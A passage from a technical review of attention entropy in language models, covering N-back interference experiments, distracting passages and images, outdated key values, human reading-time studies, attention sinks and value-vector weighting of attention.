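*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a different memory task, in which small models read prompts that assigned values to keys and later asked for one of the values. When Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong value, a probe of its final layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. Repeating the right assignment near the question raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 in one condition. This improvement does not distinguish between the two accounts, because repetition gives attention a closer and more frequent target as well as a fresh copy of the content.

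### Sharpening attention and removing the distractors' letters

Gong next changed the models and measured d′ again. Sharpening and flattening divide the logits of the three most important heads by a temperature, as in the earlier experiments with one-layer models. The removal of letter content works differently:

1. Average the model's internal vectors for each of the 20 letters and subtract the overall mean. The results span 19 directions that together encode which letter a line contains.
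2. At each test letter, find the part of every earlier line's vectors that lies in these directions.
3. Remove half of that part at every layer, except on the target's line.

This obscures the identity of the distractor letters but leaves the target and all positions intact. The removal requires knowing where the target is, so it can test a cause but isn't a practical remedy.

| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
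|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads (τ = 0.67) | +0.05 |
| Flatten the top three heads (τ = 2) | −0.32 |
| Replace the output of the top ten heads with its average | −0.93 |
| Replace the output of ten random heads with its average | 0.00 |
| Remove half of the distractors' letter content | +0.60 |
| Remove all of it | +0.46 |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter content | −1.54 |

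Flattening and the removal of the target's letter were tested only at N = 2 and 3, and the other interventions at N = 2 to 4. Removing half of the distractors' letter content raised d′ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. In the random-subspace control, removing 19 arbitrary directions from the same lines did not help. Gong also repeated Xiong and colleagues' intervention, which removes a single direction at the answer positions, and found a median gain of 0.11.

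For fixed logits, sharpening always lowers a head's entropy and flattening raises it. The heads the task depends on therefore do worse with much higher entropy but hardly better with lower entropy. When Gong changed the temperature of every head at once, mild or moderate flattening gave the best d′ in 19 of 30 cases, the original temperature in nine and sharpening in two. If general dispersion were limiting these models, sharpening should have given the best d′ far more often.

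Removing letter content helped almost entirely by reducing false alarms, whose median rate fell from 0.23 to 0.09, while the hit rate rose only from 0.81 to 0.83. Gong reset the decision threshold after each change, so the split between fewer false alarms and more hits depends partly on that choice. The removal therefore did little to reduce misses, the errors in which attention was usually on the target. The cause of those misses is less clear than the overall gain suggests.

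### Why sharpening a few heads does little

Gong explains the difference with a simple model of the decision. The model's final decision variable contains a signal from the target, letter content from distractors, and other noise. Its sensitivity is

d′ = (S + b) / √(D² + Z²)

S is the distance that the signal puts between matches and non-matches. The bias b is the change in that distance due to distractors, and it is negative when lures push non-matches towards "match". D is the spread that distractors add to the decision variable, and Z is the spread from everything else. Removing a fraction α of all distractor content shrinks both b and D:

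d′(α) = (S + (1 − α)b) / √((1 − α)²D² + Z²)

With S = 3, b = −1, D = 0.8 and Z = 1, d′ is 1.56. Removing half of the distractor content raises it to 2.32. If one head supplies 5% of that content and sharpening removes half of the head's share, the total falls by only 2.5% and d′ rises to 1.60. The other 95% reaches the decision through heads and layers that the sharpening does not affect.

The formula also predicts that removing all the distractor content will help most, giving a d′ of 3 in this example. In the experiment, however, full removal helped less than half removal, and Gong notes that the formula does not account for this. One likely reason is that real models use some of the removed directions for other purposes, and a linear formula leaves out the side effects of removing them.

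A head's value vectors also limit how much sharpening helps. By the middle layers, earlier heads may already have added information about neighbouring letters to the vectors on the target's line, in which case a head that puts all its weight on that line still copies information about the neighbours along with the target.

Sharpening can make attention worse on lure trials. If a head puts 70% of its weight on the lure and 30% on the target, a temperature of 0.67 raises the lure's share to 78%. Adaptive temperature would have the same problem, since it can't change which position ranks first. The small gain from sharpening is therefore evidence against the claim that errors come from attention that is too diffuse, but not against the claim that some heads give the most weight to the wrong position.

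### Removing letters can also redirect attention

The gain of 0.60 is good evidence that distractors' letters harm performance, but weaker evidence of how. Gong removed the letter content at every layer, and heads compute both keys and values from the same vectors. Heads that attend to matches for the current letter should therefore attend less to the lure.

For example, suppose a matching letter adds 3 to a position's logit, and halving the letter content halves this to 1.5. The lure then gets 4.5 times the attention weight of an otherwise identical position without the letter, down from 20 times. Some of the improvement could therefore come from attention moving away from the lure, rather than from cleaner content at unchanged attention weights. Gong's formula does not cover this possibility because it assumes that the routes by which distractors reach the decision are fixed.

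Freezing all attention weights at their original values and removing letter content only from the value vectors would separate the two effects, but Gong does not report this test. The two interventions also differ in scale, since sharpening changes three heads while the removal affects every layer. The experiment that changed the temperature of all heads partly addresses this problem, because it was equally broad and sharpening still rarely helped.

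### Exceptions and larger models

In the two largest models that Gong tested, and in GPT-2 Large, attention often missed the target:

| Model | Misses with attention elsewhere, 2-back | Misses with attention elsewhere, 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 72% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68% | 51% |
| Median of 14 models, without GPT-2 Large | 16% | 7% |

The figures for GPT-2 Large mean little because its top heads attend to neither the target's line nor the lines next to it. The median includes Qwen2.5-14B but doesn't show how much that model differs from the rest.

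The top heads also matter less in Qwen2.5-14B than in Pythia-1B. Replacing the output of ten of them lowered d′ by 0.48 in 2-back and 0.17 in 3-back in Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 1.81 and 1.70 in Pythia-1B. The larger model seems to spread the task over more heads, so the attention of five heads describes a smaller part of what it does. Its other heads may or may not be on target when these five are off target.

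Evidence that doesn't rely on individual heads is stronger in this model. The probe classified 99.8% of the model's lure false alarms as lures in 2-back and 95% in 3-back. Removing half of the distractors' letter content raised the model's d′ from 2.42 to 2.88 in 2-back and from 1.60 to 3.38 in 3-back, so it did better on 3-back with the removal than on 2-back without it. Across the 15 models, larger models tended to benefit more from the removal.

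All of these results come from one family of tasks and from models with at most 14 billion parameters, which excludes Llama 3.1 70B and its near-perfect 2-back retrieval. Hu and Lewis also let their models write out the earlier letter before comparing it, while Gong's models had to answer with a single symbol. Asking the models to first recite all the recent letters improved retrieval even in the weakest. Hu and Lewis treat this as a different task because it allows rehearsal, but the improvement fits the idea that these models can often find an item they fail to use in an immediate decision.

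### Distracting images and passages

Distractors can affect a model's answer through another route even when attention at the answer position looks almost unchanged. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models, which read both images and text, questions about one image while adding up to five irrelevant images. With five irrelevant images, accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points on average. Replacing them with black images of the same size reduced the loss to 3.2 points, so most of the loss came from the images' content rather than the additional positions.

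One of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had lost 13.1 points, and naming the right image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of them. At the position where this model answers, the share of attention on images rose only from 3.6% to 5.1% when the distractors appeared. The change was larger at the words of the question, where the relevant image's share of the attention to images fell to between 23% and 39%.

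Huynh and colleagues then blocked attention from text to the irrelevant images in the middle layers. This corrected 47% of the errors that distractors had caused and made 5% of the previously correct answers wrong. Blocking attention between images in the same layers corrected 10% of the errors and made 57% of the correct answers wrong.

These results suggest that the precision and interference accounts can describe two stages of one process. Only attention moves information between positions, so any content that mixes with the target's must have arrived through an attention head. When the words of a question attend to an irrelevant image, they take in some of its content, and a later head then reads that content even if it attends only to the text. Gong's attention measurements cover only the important heads at the current letter, so they would not detect this kind of mixing in earlier layers.

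Attention weights may also play a role in other experiments with distracting text. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences and found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking put much more attention on the distracting tokens when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is a correlation, and the model may attend more to distractors because it is already failing to solve the problem. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) examined a question whose answer was "Berlin" after an irrelevant passage that brought in "Computers". Support for "Berlin" fell because some heads contributed less from the question, not because the added content directly counted against the answer. The passage may have taken attention weight from the question.

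### Old values that compete with new ones

Lures in N-back resemble outdated entries in a log, which match the question in everything except position. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, showed models a stream of updates to 46 keys, such as "visual art" or "landform", and then asked for the latest value of each. As the number of updates per key rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The errors were at first mostly values from just before the latest one, but with more updates the models increasingly gave much older values or values that had never appeared.

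Telling the models to forget the earlier updates barely helped, and errors then clustered around the instruction. A simulated exchange that appeared to close the old task and open a new one worked much better. With it, Gemini Flash 2.0 did as well after 150 updates as it had after 30 to 45 without it.

Wang and Sun attribute the decline to interference rather than length. But their fixed-length test varied how many of the 46 keys a model had to report, not how many old values each key had. They also did not measure attention, and softmax dilution would also produce a decline. If the latest value's logit exceeds each old value's by 5, its attention weight falls from 0.99 after 3 updates to 0.27 after 400.

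A follow-up with 39 models shows that dilution among equal competitors can't be the whole explanation. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) used the same kind of stream but asked for either the first or the latest value of each key. Both questions followed identical text, so the number of competing values was the same. At 300 values per key, average accuracy was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the models' attention may favour early positions, but they did not test this inside the models.

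The size of the problem varies greatly between models. On a scale that combines accuracy at all tested lengths and has a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest values, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 and 170. Cohen and Kincaid (2026) likewise conclude in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* that modern systems can substantially reduce interference between associated items.

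## Human reading data as a test of entropy as a measure of interference

Similar items also compete when people read. At a verb, a reader has to identify its subject, which may be many words back. According to cue-based retrieval theory, the verb supplies cues such as "subject" and "animate", and memory compares them with the features of all earlier items at once. When several items match, retrieval becomes slower or less reliable, which psychologists call similarity-based interference.

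*If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theory with an experiment by Van Dyke (2002). People read "was complaining" more slowly after "the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous" than after "the resident who was living near the dangerous warehouse". Both versions mention a warehouse, but the warehouse is the subject of a verb only in the slower one, so only there does it match one of the cues.

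An attention head works similarly, with its query serving as the cues and its keys as the features. Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, proposed that diffuse attention at a verb is a sign of this competition. If they are right, entropy should be high at the words where retrieval is hard for people.

### A subject, a verb and a distractor

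In sentences that begin like "The slogan on the poster was", the second noun and the verb can each be singular or plural. "Slogan" is the target and "poster" is a distractor. A hypothetical head at the verb attends only to the five earlier words. It adds 3 to a word's logit if the word is the subject, and 2 if the word is a noun that agrees with the verb in number. All other logits are zero.

| Beginning of the sentence | Weight on "slogan" | Weight on the distractor | Entropy (nats) |
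|---|---|---|---|
| The slogan on the posters was | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| The slogan on the poster was | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| The slogan on the poster were | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| The slogan on the posters were | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

With either verb, entropy is higher when the distractor agrees with the verb. The largest difference, however, is the rise of 0.52 nats from the first row to the third, and the distractor does not agree with the verb in either row. Entropy rises there because "slogan" no longer agrees with the verb and so stands out less. High entropy can therefore mean that a competitor matches well or that the target matches badly.

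Human reading times follow a different pattern. Cue-based retrieval theory predicts that an agreeing distractor slows readers down in the grammatical sentences (with "was"), but a meta-analysis that Ryu and Lewis cite found little or no slowdown. Nicenboim and colleagues (2018) designed a study of 185 readers to enlarge the effect and measured a slowdown of 9 milliseconds, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18. In the ungrammatical sentences, people read "were" slightly faster after "posters" than after "poster". One explanation is that readers who retrieve "posters" don't notice the error, so they spend no time repairing it.

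### Entropy in a head that finds subjects

Ryu and Lewis ran GPT-2 on the sentences from several such experiments. To find a suitable head among the model's 144, they measured how often each head's largest attention weight at a verb was on the verb's subject. The best head did this for 59% of 49,145 subject–verb pairs. Always choosing the word just before the verb would have been right 42% of the time.

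Ryu and Lewis measured both the entropy of this head and its weight on the subject. When the distractor agreed with the verb, entropy was higher and the weight on the subject was lower, in both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Entropy was therefore higher in the sentences that people read faster, and it can't be converted directly into reading time. Ryu and Lewis based their predictions of reading time on surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word in its context. An agreeing distractor lowered the surprisal of the verb in most of the ungrammatical sentences and had no effect in the grammatical ones, much as in the human data.

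Entropy matched human reading data less well for reflexive pronouns, as in "The basketball coach who trained the star players usually blamed themselves". Here too, a large study found that a matching distractor speeds up reading. GPT-2's surprisal also fell when the distractor matched, but entropy and the attention weight on the target hardly changed. The head that Ryu and Lewis used for pronouns picked out the right noun only 44% of the time, so the choice of head may explain the poor result.

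### Relative clauses

Relative clauses support entropy more strongly because surprisal fails to predict one of the main effects. People read "called" more slowly in "the firemen that the residents called" than in "the firemen that called the residents". In the slower version, the words "the residents" reveal the type of clause before the verb, so the verb should not be surprising.

In their 2022 talk *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval*, Ryu and Lewis reported that GPT-2's surprisal was the same at both verbs, while entropy over all its heads was higher at the slower one. They developed this account in *Memory for prediction*, a 2025 paper in the Journal of Memory and Language. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (Dotlačil and Takmaz, 2026) describes the two measures in this account as complementary,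 with entropy predicting the difficulty at the verb and surprisal predicting a separate slowdown at "the residents". Ryu and Lewis added words to the start of some sentences to equalise the number of tokens, so the extra entropy doesn't come from a longer context.

Dotlačil and Takmaz found the same contrast at the verb in a different model, which passes its input through one block six times. Over 24 pairs of sentences, surprisal did not differ (t = 0.1, where t is the average difference divided by its standard error), but entropy at the fifth pass was higher in the harder clause (t = 12.8).

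Their main interest was another measure, the model's energy, part of which comes from attention. Leaving aside a scaling factor, for a single head this part is

attention energy = −(average logit) − entropy

where the average gives each logit its attention weight. High energy should mean that a word is hard to integrate, but higher entropy lowers the energy. Energy can still be high at a difficult word if nothing earlier in the sentence matches it well, because the average logit is then low. In three collections of reading times, total energy improved predictions beyond surprisal and entropy together.

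In the slogan example, an agreeing distractor lowers the attention energy by 0.24 in the ungrammatical sentences and by 0.04 in the grammatical ones. This resembles the human pattern, in which the distractor slightly speeds up reading of ungrammatical sentences and has almost no effect on grammatical ones. Entropy, however, rises in both. The example is invented, so it isn't evidence about people, but it suggests that studies of entropy should also report how well the attended words match.

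### Reading times for whole texts

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, asked whether attention also predicts how long people spend on the words of ordinary texts, which, unlike experimental sentences, are not built to cause interference. They left out each word's attention to itself, rescaled the weights on the earlier tokens to sum to one, and divided the entropy by its maximum for that number of tokens. By this measure, "The slogan on the posters were" would score 0.59 at the verb, and the version with "poster" would score 0.42.

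They calculated the measure for every head in GPT-2's top layer and summed the results. In the best version, they first multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head would add from that position. This reduces the influence of attention sinks, which get a lot of weight but contribute very little.

Oh and Schuler also tested distance measures, which capture how much attention changes from one word to the next. The most successful was the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights. It is 0 if the weights stay the same and 2 if all the weight moves from one token to another, a change that would leave the entropy at zero.

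They used two collections of data:

- Natural Stories contains ten stories of 10,245 words in total, which 181 people read by pressing a key for each new word (self-paced reading).
- The Dundee Corpus records the eye movements of ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. The measure was go-past time, the time from first looking at a word until the eyes move on to the right of it, including any rereading.

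The comparison model included word length, position in the sentence, word frequency and GPT-2 surprisal. In Natural Stories, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy predicted 6.87 ms more reading time per word, against 2.56 ms for surprisal. Once entropy was in the model, adding the Manhattan distance did not significantly improve it. In the Dundee Corpus, entropy had no significant effect. The Manhattan distance predicted an increase of 1.05 ms, against 3.81 ms for surprisal.

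A word's entropy was the sum over its tokens, so a word that GPT-2 splits into two tokens can score about twice as high as a single-token word. The comparison model accounted for word length and frequency but not for the number of tokens. Part of the 6.87 ms could therefore come from splitting rather than from diffuse attention.

Yoshida and colleagues repeated the entropy analysis on Natural Stories with newly trained transformers and more control variables. A difference of one standard deviation in normalised entropy predicted a 1.77 ms difference in reading time, about half a percent of the 335 ms average. The effect was significant in all three training runs.

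The effect was larger, at 2.91 ms, in a model called Transformer Grammar, which also receives the grammatical structure of each sentence. When a phrase ends, the model replaces the phrase's words with a single vector, and later words can attend only to that vector. The measure also predicted reading times independently of how far back the relevant phrases were. Yoshida and colleagues take this as evidence that the measure reflects interference and not the fading of memories over time.

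That conclusion seems too strong for this model. In "The slogan on the posters were", the whole subject phrase has ended before the verb, so "slogan" and "posters" are no longer separate positions. The same is true of the resident and the warehouse in Van Dyke's example. Entropy at the verb therefore can't measure competition between such nouns. It still predicts reading times better than the ordinary transformer's entropy does, so it must reflect competition between larger units, or something else.

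### A partial failure to replicate

In *Aggregated Transformer Attention Measures Predict Reading Times Beyond Surprisal*, Mielczarek and Kallmeyer tested similar measures on Provo, another collection of eye movements. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Medium on single sentences. Each standard deviation of raw entropy, averaged over heads, predicted about 3 ms of go-past time beyond what surprisal predicted. Normalised entropy had no reliable effect. Once they controlled for a word's position in the sentence, neither raw entropy nor their three other attention measures had a reliable effect.

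Raw entropy can rise because more words are visible, so this result could mean that raw entropy predicts reading times only because it tracks position. Mielczarek and Kallmeyer point out that position may itself reflect a growing load on memory, in which case controlling for position would remove part of the real effect.

| Study | Reading data | Measure | Effect per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
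| Oh and Schuler | Natural Stories, self-paced | Normalised entropy | 6.87 ms |
| Oh and Schuler | Dundee, eye movements | Normalised entropy | Not significant |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Natural Stories, self-paced | Normalised entropy, ordinary transformer | 1.77 ms |
| Mielczarek and Kallmeyer | Provo, eye movements | Raw entropy | About 3 ms, not significant after controlling for position |
| Mielczarek and Kallmeyer | Provo, eye movements | Normalised entropy | No reliable effect |

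The two positive results for normalised entropy come from the same stories and readers, so Yoshida and colleagues replicated the finding with new models but not with new people. Both failures involve go-past times. People usually can't look back in self-paced reading, so they may depend more on memory there, but differences between the texts or the models could also explain the mixed results.

### Weight on the subject in a model with one head

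When researchers choose a head by hand, the result can depend on which one they choose. In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, Timkey and Linzen (2023) examined GPT-2's subject–verb heads on sentences such as "The drawer with the knife really cuts". The head that Ryu and Lewis had used responded to distractors that agreed with the verb in number but not to ones that suited its meaning, like "knife", while another head did the reverse.

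They avoided the choice by building a recurrent network with a single attention head, which makes one retrieval from earlier words at each step. This is also closer to theories of human memory than 144 simultaneous retrievals. Their measure was not entropy but the subject's share of the weight on the two nouns:

subject's share = weight on subject / (weight on subject + weight on distractor)

This share depends only on the logit gap between the two nouns. In the slogan example, it is 0.95 for both "poster was" and "poster were", although their entropies are 0.30 and 0.68 nats. The share therefore distinguishes competition between the nouns from a poor match with the subject, which entropy does not.

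Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg (2022) collected judgements rather than reading times, showing people a verb and asking whether it could continue a phrase. People accepted a wrong verb more often when the distractor suited the verb in number or in meaning, and the two effects added up. In the network, the subject's share of attention fell in the same conditions, and the effects were again additive.

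The effect sizes matched the human data less well. With no matching distractor, people correctly rejected 75% to 90% of the verbs, but the subject's share was only 0.53 to 0.56, which corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.2. The network often spread its attention over many earlier words. Distractors that matched in meaning also affected the network less than those that matched in number, while people were equally susceptible to both.

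Mielczarek et al. (2025), in *Modelling Expectation-based and Memory-based Predictors of Human Reading Times*, instead trained a small transformer's heads to follow grammatical relations. They used its attention weights to measure the effort of connecting related words, and this measure helped to predict self-paced reading times.

### From slow readers to wrong answers

These studies give reasonable evidence that entropy tracks the difficulty people have when reading, at least at the verbs of relative clauses and in Natural Stories. They can't show that entropy causes a model's errors, because reading times measure human behavior and the model may not be making an error at that word. In Ryu and Lewis's grammatical sentences, an agreeing distractor raised entropy in the subject–verb head without raising GPT-2's surprisal at the correct verb.

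Timkey and Linzen (2026) intervened on the four subject–verb heads that Ryu and Lewis identified in GPT-2 in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*. They used 48 sentences like "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits if the subject is the flower and "made" fits if it is the bed. A score of 1 means the model prefers "blooming" as much as it does after "The flower is", and a score of 0 means it responds as it does after "The bed is".

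The unchanged model scored 0.94 on average. When Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend only to the distractor at the verb, the score fell to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject. They also switched attention between the two nouns, first in these subject–verb heads and then in four random heads. The switch had a significantly larger effect in the subject–verb heads when measured on the model's predictions for its whole vocabulary, but not when measured on the chosen pairs of words. Other heads may carry the same information, or the subject–verb heads may have mattered more earlier in training.

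The experiment tested where the heads attended, not how widely they spread their attention, since a head forced onto a single word has zero entropy whichever word it is. To test the spread, researchers could flatten the same heads' attention with a higher softmax temperature and see whether the model starts to prefer "made".

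## What entropy leaves out about an attention head

Ryu and Lewis, like Oh and Schuler, computed entropy from the attention weights of GPT-2. In most of this model's layers, more than half of the weight goes to the first position, whatever the text is about. Researchers call a position that attracts weight regardless of its content an attention sink. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) tested the smallest GPT-2 on 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11 of 12, an average of 56% of the weight from tokens in the second half of a sample went to the first position.

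An attention sink can give a head low entropy, which makes it look focused when it isn't. Entropy also doesn't capture the value vectors, the head's function, or how earlier layers mixed information between tokens.

### A sink can hide an even spread

In a row of 24 positions, a head might put 0.9 of its weight on the first token and spread the rest evenly. The entropy is then 0.64 nats, or 0.20 after normalisation, which looks like sharp focus. If we leave out the first token and rescale the other weights, the row is uniform and its normalised entropy is 1.

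For a sink with weight s, the entropy splits into two parts:

H = h(s) + (1 − s) · H(rest)

Here h(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) is the entropy of the split between the sink and everything else, and H(rest) is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling. With s = 0.9, h(s) is 0.33 nats and H(rest) is multiplied by only 0.1. If the head moved its non-sink weight from a single letter to an even spread over all 23, its total entropy would rise only from 0.33 to 0.64 nats. Changing the sink's weight has a much larger effect. If s then fell from 0.9 to 0.5 with the other weights still even, total entropy would rise from 0.64 to 2.26 nats.

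Entropy can therefore rise because a head has started to perform its function. An idle head that puts 0.98 of its attention weight on the sink and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.16 nats. If it then splits its weight equally between the target and the sink, its entropy rises to 0.69 nats.

Sinks are very common in large models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B gave the first token more than 80% of their weight on average, as did 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. The average entropy over all heads in the larger models therefore mostly describes sinks, and it would probably fall with model size even if the other heads behaved the same at every size. Sinks may also explain why the heads in Llama 3.1 70B gave the N-back target so little weight in Hu and Lewis's test.

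A sink's strength also varies with text length and layer. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that sinks tended to weaken as texts got longer, which would raise entropy beyond the increase from ordinary dilution. In Llama-2-7B, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found little attention weight on the first token in the initial layers, then a sudden jump around layer 2. A similar jump might explain why the small Llama model in *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* had its highest entropy in layer 1 and some of its lowest in layers 2 and 3.

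Leaving out the first token doesn't always remove every sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found additional, weaker sinks in 11 model families. They mostly arise in the middle layers and last for a varying number of layers. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that language tags and punctuation attracted the excess weight in a translation model, so filtering out sinks in that model requires selecting tokens by type rather than position.

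### Why sinks form

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when it has nothing to contribute. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) studies a task in which a model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger token appears and zero at every other position. The paper proves that a one-layer softmax model can get arbitrarily close to a perfect score only by putting almost all its weight on the first token at every position without a trigger.

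The proof rests on a conflict between the two parts of the task. The model can output zero while giving an ordinary token substantial weight only if that token's value vector is close to zero. But the same value matrix has to pass on the token's content when the trigger appears. The first token has no content in this task, so it can receive weight without causing the conflict. With ReLU attention, whose weights do not have to sum to one, a model can solve the task perfectly with no weight on the first token.

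Barbero and colleagues describe a head of this kind in Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token, which has the shortest value vector in the example they plot.

They also propose that sinks keep tokens from mixing too much across many layers. When they replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt, the change spread much further through Gemma's internal vectors without the marker that opens the text. This supports their explanation, but removing the marker may also have damaged the model in other ways. In small models they trained with a marker always first, removing it eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Researchers who want entropy without the sink should therefore exclude the marker from the entropy calculation but keep it in the model's input.

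Small models trained on short sequences may have fewer sinks. Barbero and colleagues found almost none in models of about 120 million parameters trained on texts of 128 tokens, but many in models trained on longer texts. Gong and Zhang's models, trained on 24 letters, may therefore be less affected than pretrained models. But Ran-Milo's one-layer models developed strong sinks on short sequences when the task required zero output, so length isn't the only factor.

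In GPT-2 the sink depends on position, not on the first word. When Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel blanked out the first token's own vector, the token's share of attention stayed at 56%. When they gave it the second token's position code, its share fell to 2%. When they set a learned constant in the queries to zero, its share fell to 25%. Many other models have no such constant and still form sinks, so a method that removes sinks from GPT-2 may not work in other models.

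Two sinks with the same attention pattern can also do different things. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied image transformers. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal, and setting these vectors to zero hardly changed the model's final representations. Other sinks had value vectors of normal length and sent the same information to many positions, so removing their contribution changed the result. Leaving a sink out of an entropy calculation makes sense for the first kind, but for the second it discards part of what the head does. These results come from image models without a causal mask, so the proportions of the two kinds could be quite different in language models.

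### Long, short and opposing value vectors

A large weight on a very short value vector has little effect on a head's output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring each token's contribution by its attention weight times the length of its vector after multiplication by the value and output matrices.

They tested this on BERT, a language model without a causal mask, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The marker that separates two paragraphs received a lot of attention, but its vectors tended to be shorter where its attention weight was larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also gave more common words shorter vectors, but attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency.

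This measure can greatly raise the entropy of the row with 0.9 on the first token. If the first token's vector is one twentieth as long as the others, its contribution is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, compared with 0.1 for all the other tokens together. Rescaled to sum to one, the shares are 0.31 and 0.69, and the normalised entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.88. Oh and Schuler's best predictor of reading times used this kind of weighting. In N-back, the vectors of different letters may be similar in length, so the correction probably matters most for the sink.

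Length alone still misses vectors that cancel each other out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, multiply the attention weight by two further factors:

contribution = attention weight × (length of value vector / length of output) × cosine

The cosine is 1 if a value vector points in the same direction as the output and −1 if it points the opposite way. The contributions in a row sum to one, but some can be negative. For example, a head might give weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three value vectors of length 1, with the second pointing left and the others right. The output has length 0.4, and the contributions are 1.5, −0.75 and 0.25. Shannon entropy isn't defined for negative values, so we can't simply replace the attention weights with contributions when computing it.

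In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contributions across all tokens, and 45% when the first token was excluded. Adding vector length raised the 45% to 58%, while adding direction instead raised it to 83%. For tokens after the first, attention weights are therefore a moderate guide to what a head takes in, and most of the missing information is in the direction of the vectors.

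Cunningham and Muça Cirone also found that the first token's value vectors tend to point away from those of the other tokens. They suggest this cancels the combined effect of many small weights. When they shrank the first token's vectors in the layers with sinks, the model's predictions got steadily worse, so even a sink with a short vector can matter.

### Heads that should spread their attention

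Some tasks require diffuse attention. A head can find the share of "t"s in b k t k r t t by attending equally to all seven letters, with a value of 1 for each "t" and 0 for every other letter. Its output is then 3/7, the correct share, and its normalised entropy is 1. If the head attended to just one letter, its entropy would be zero and it could only output 0 or 1.

Ran-Milo's trigger task also has this property. With the trigger at position 8, the model must average the tokens at positions 2 to 8. The most direct solution gives each token a weight of 1/7, which results in an entropy of 1.95 nats and a normalised entropy of 0.94. At the other positions, nearly all the weight is on the first token and entropy is close to zero, so high entropy in this head indicates that it is active rather than idle.

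Real heads can also switch between such states. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2-7B that attends in varied patterns on code but almost only to the first token on encyclopedia text. Such switching may explain why Xu and colleagues found heads whose entropy was near zero on one text but fluctuated strongly on another.

It is unclear how many heads in pretrained models average or count, because the trigger task is artificial and the Llama head's varied patterns may not be averages. The possibility still matters for the studies of problem difficulty, since harder problems may require a head to combine more facts. A head's entropy is best compared with the entropy of the pattern the task requires. In Baherwani and colleagues' parity task, that pattern was attention to three positions, which has an entropy of 1.10 nats if the weight is spread evenly.

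### Tokens mix across layers

In the first layer, a head that attends to position 4 reads the token at that position. In later layers, the position also holds information that earlier heads copied from other tokens. If a first-layer head copies the third letter into position 4, so that the position holds equal amounts of the third and fourth letters, a second-layer head with all its weight on position 4 retrieves both letters equally even though its entropy is zero.

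The number of routes information can take between two positions grows quickly with depth. Over two layers, information can get from position 3 to position 6 in four ways, because it can be at position 3, 4, 5 or 6 after the first layer. Over 12 layers there are 364 routes, and over 24 layers there are 2,600. Barbero and colleagues prove an upper limit on how strongly one token can influence another's final vector. To compute it, they multiply the attention weights along each route, counting the residual stream as extra weight on a token's own position, and add up the products. The entropy of one head describes a single step on some of these routes.

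Mixing may be weaker than these numbers suggest, because many routes carry very little information. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues extended their earlier method to the residual stream and layer normalisation, and found that attention between tokens changed the internal vectors less than researchers had assumed. In the BERT-type models they studied, a position therefore keeps much of its own token's information. How far this holds for a large causal model probably depends on the layer and the token.

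### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace questioned whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions. They mostly studied recurrent networks with an attention layer, on tasks such as classifying reviews. The weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when they left the word out. They also shuffled the weights and searched for very different weights that led to the same prediction. They often found such alternatives, and argued that the original weights therefore could not be the only explanation.

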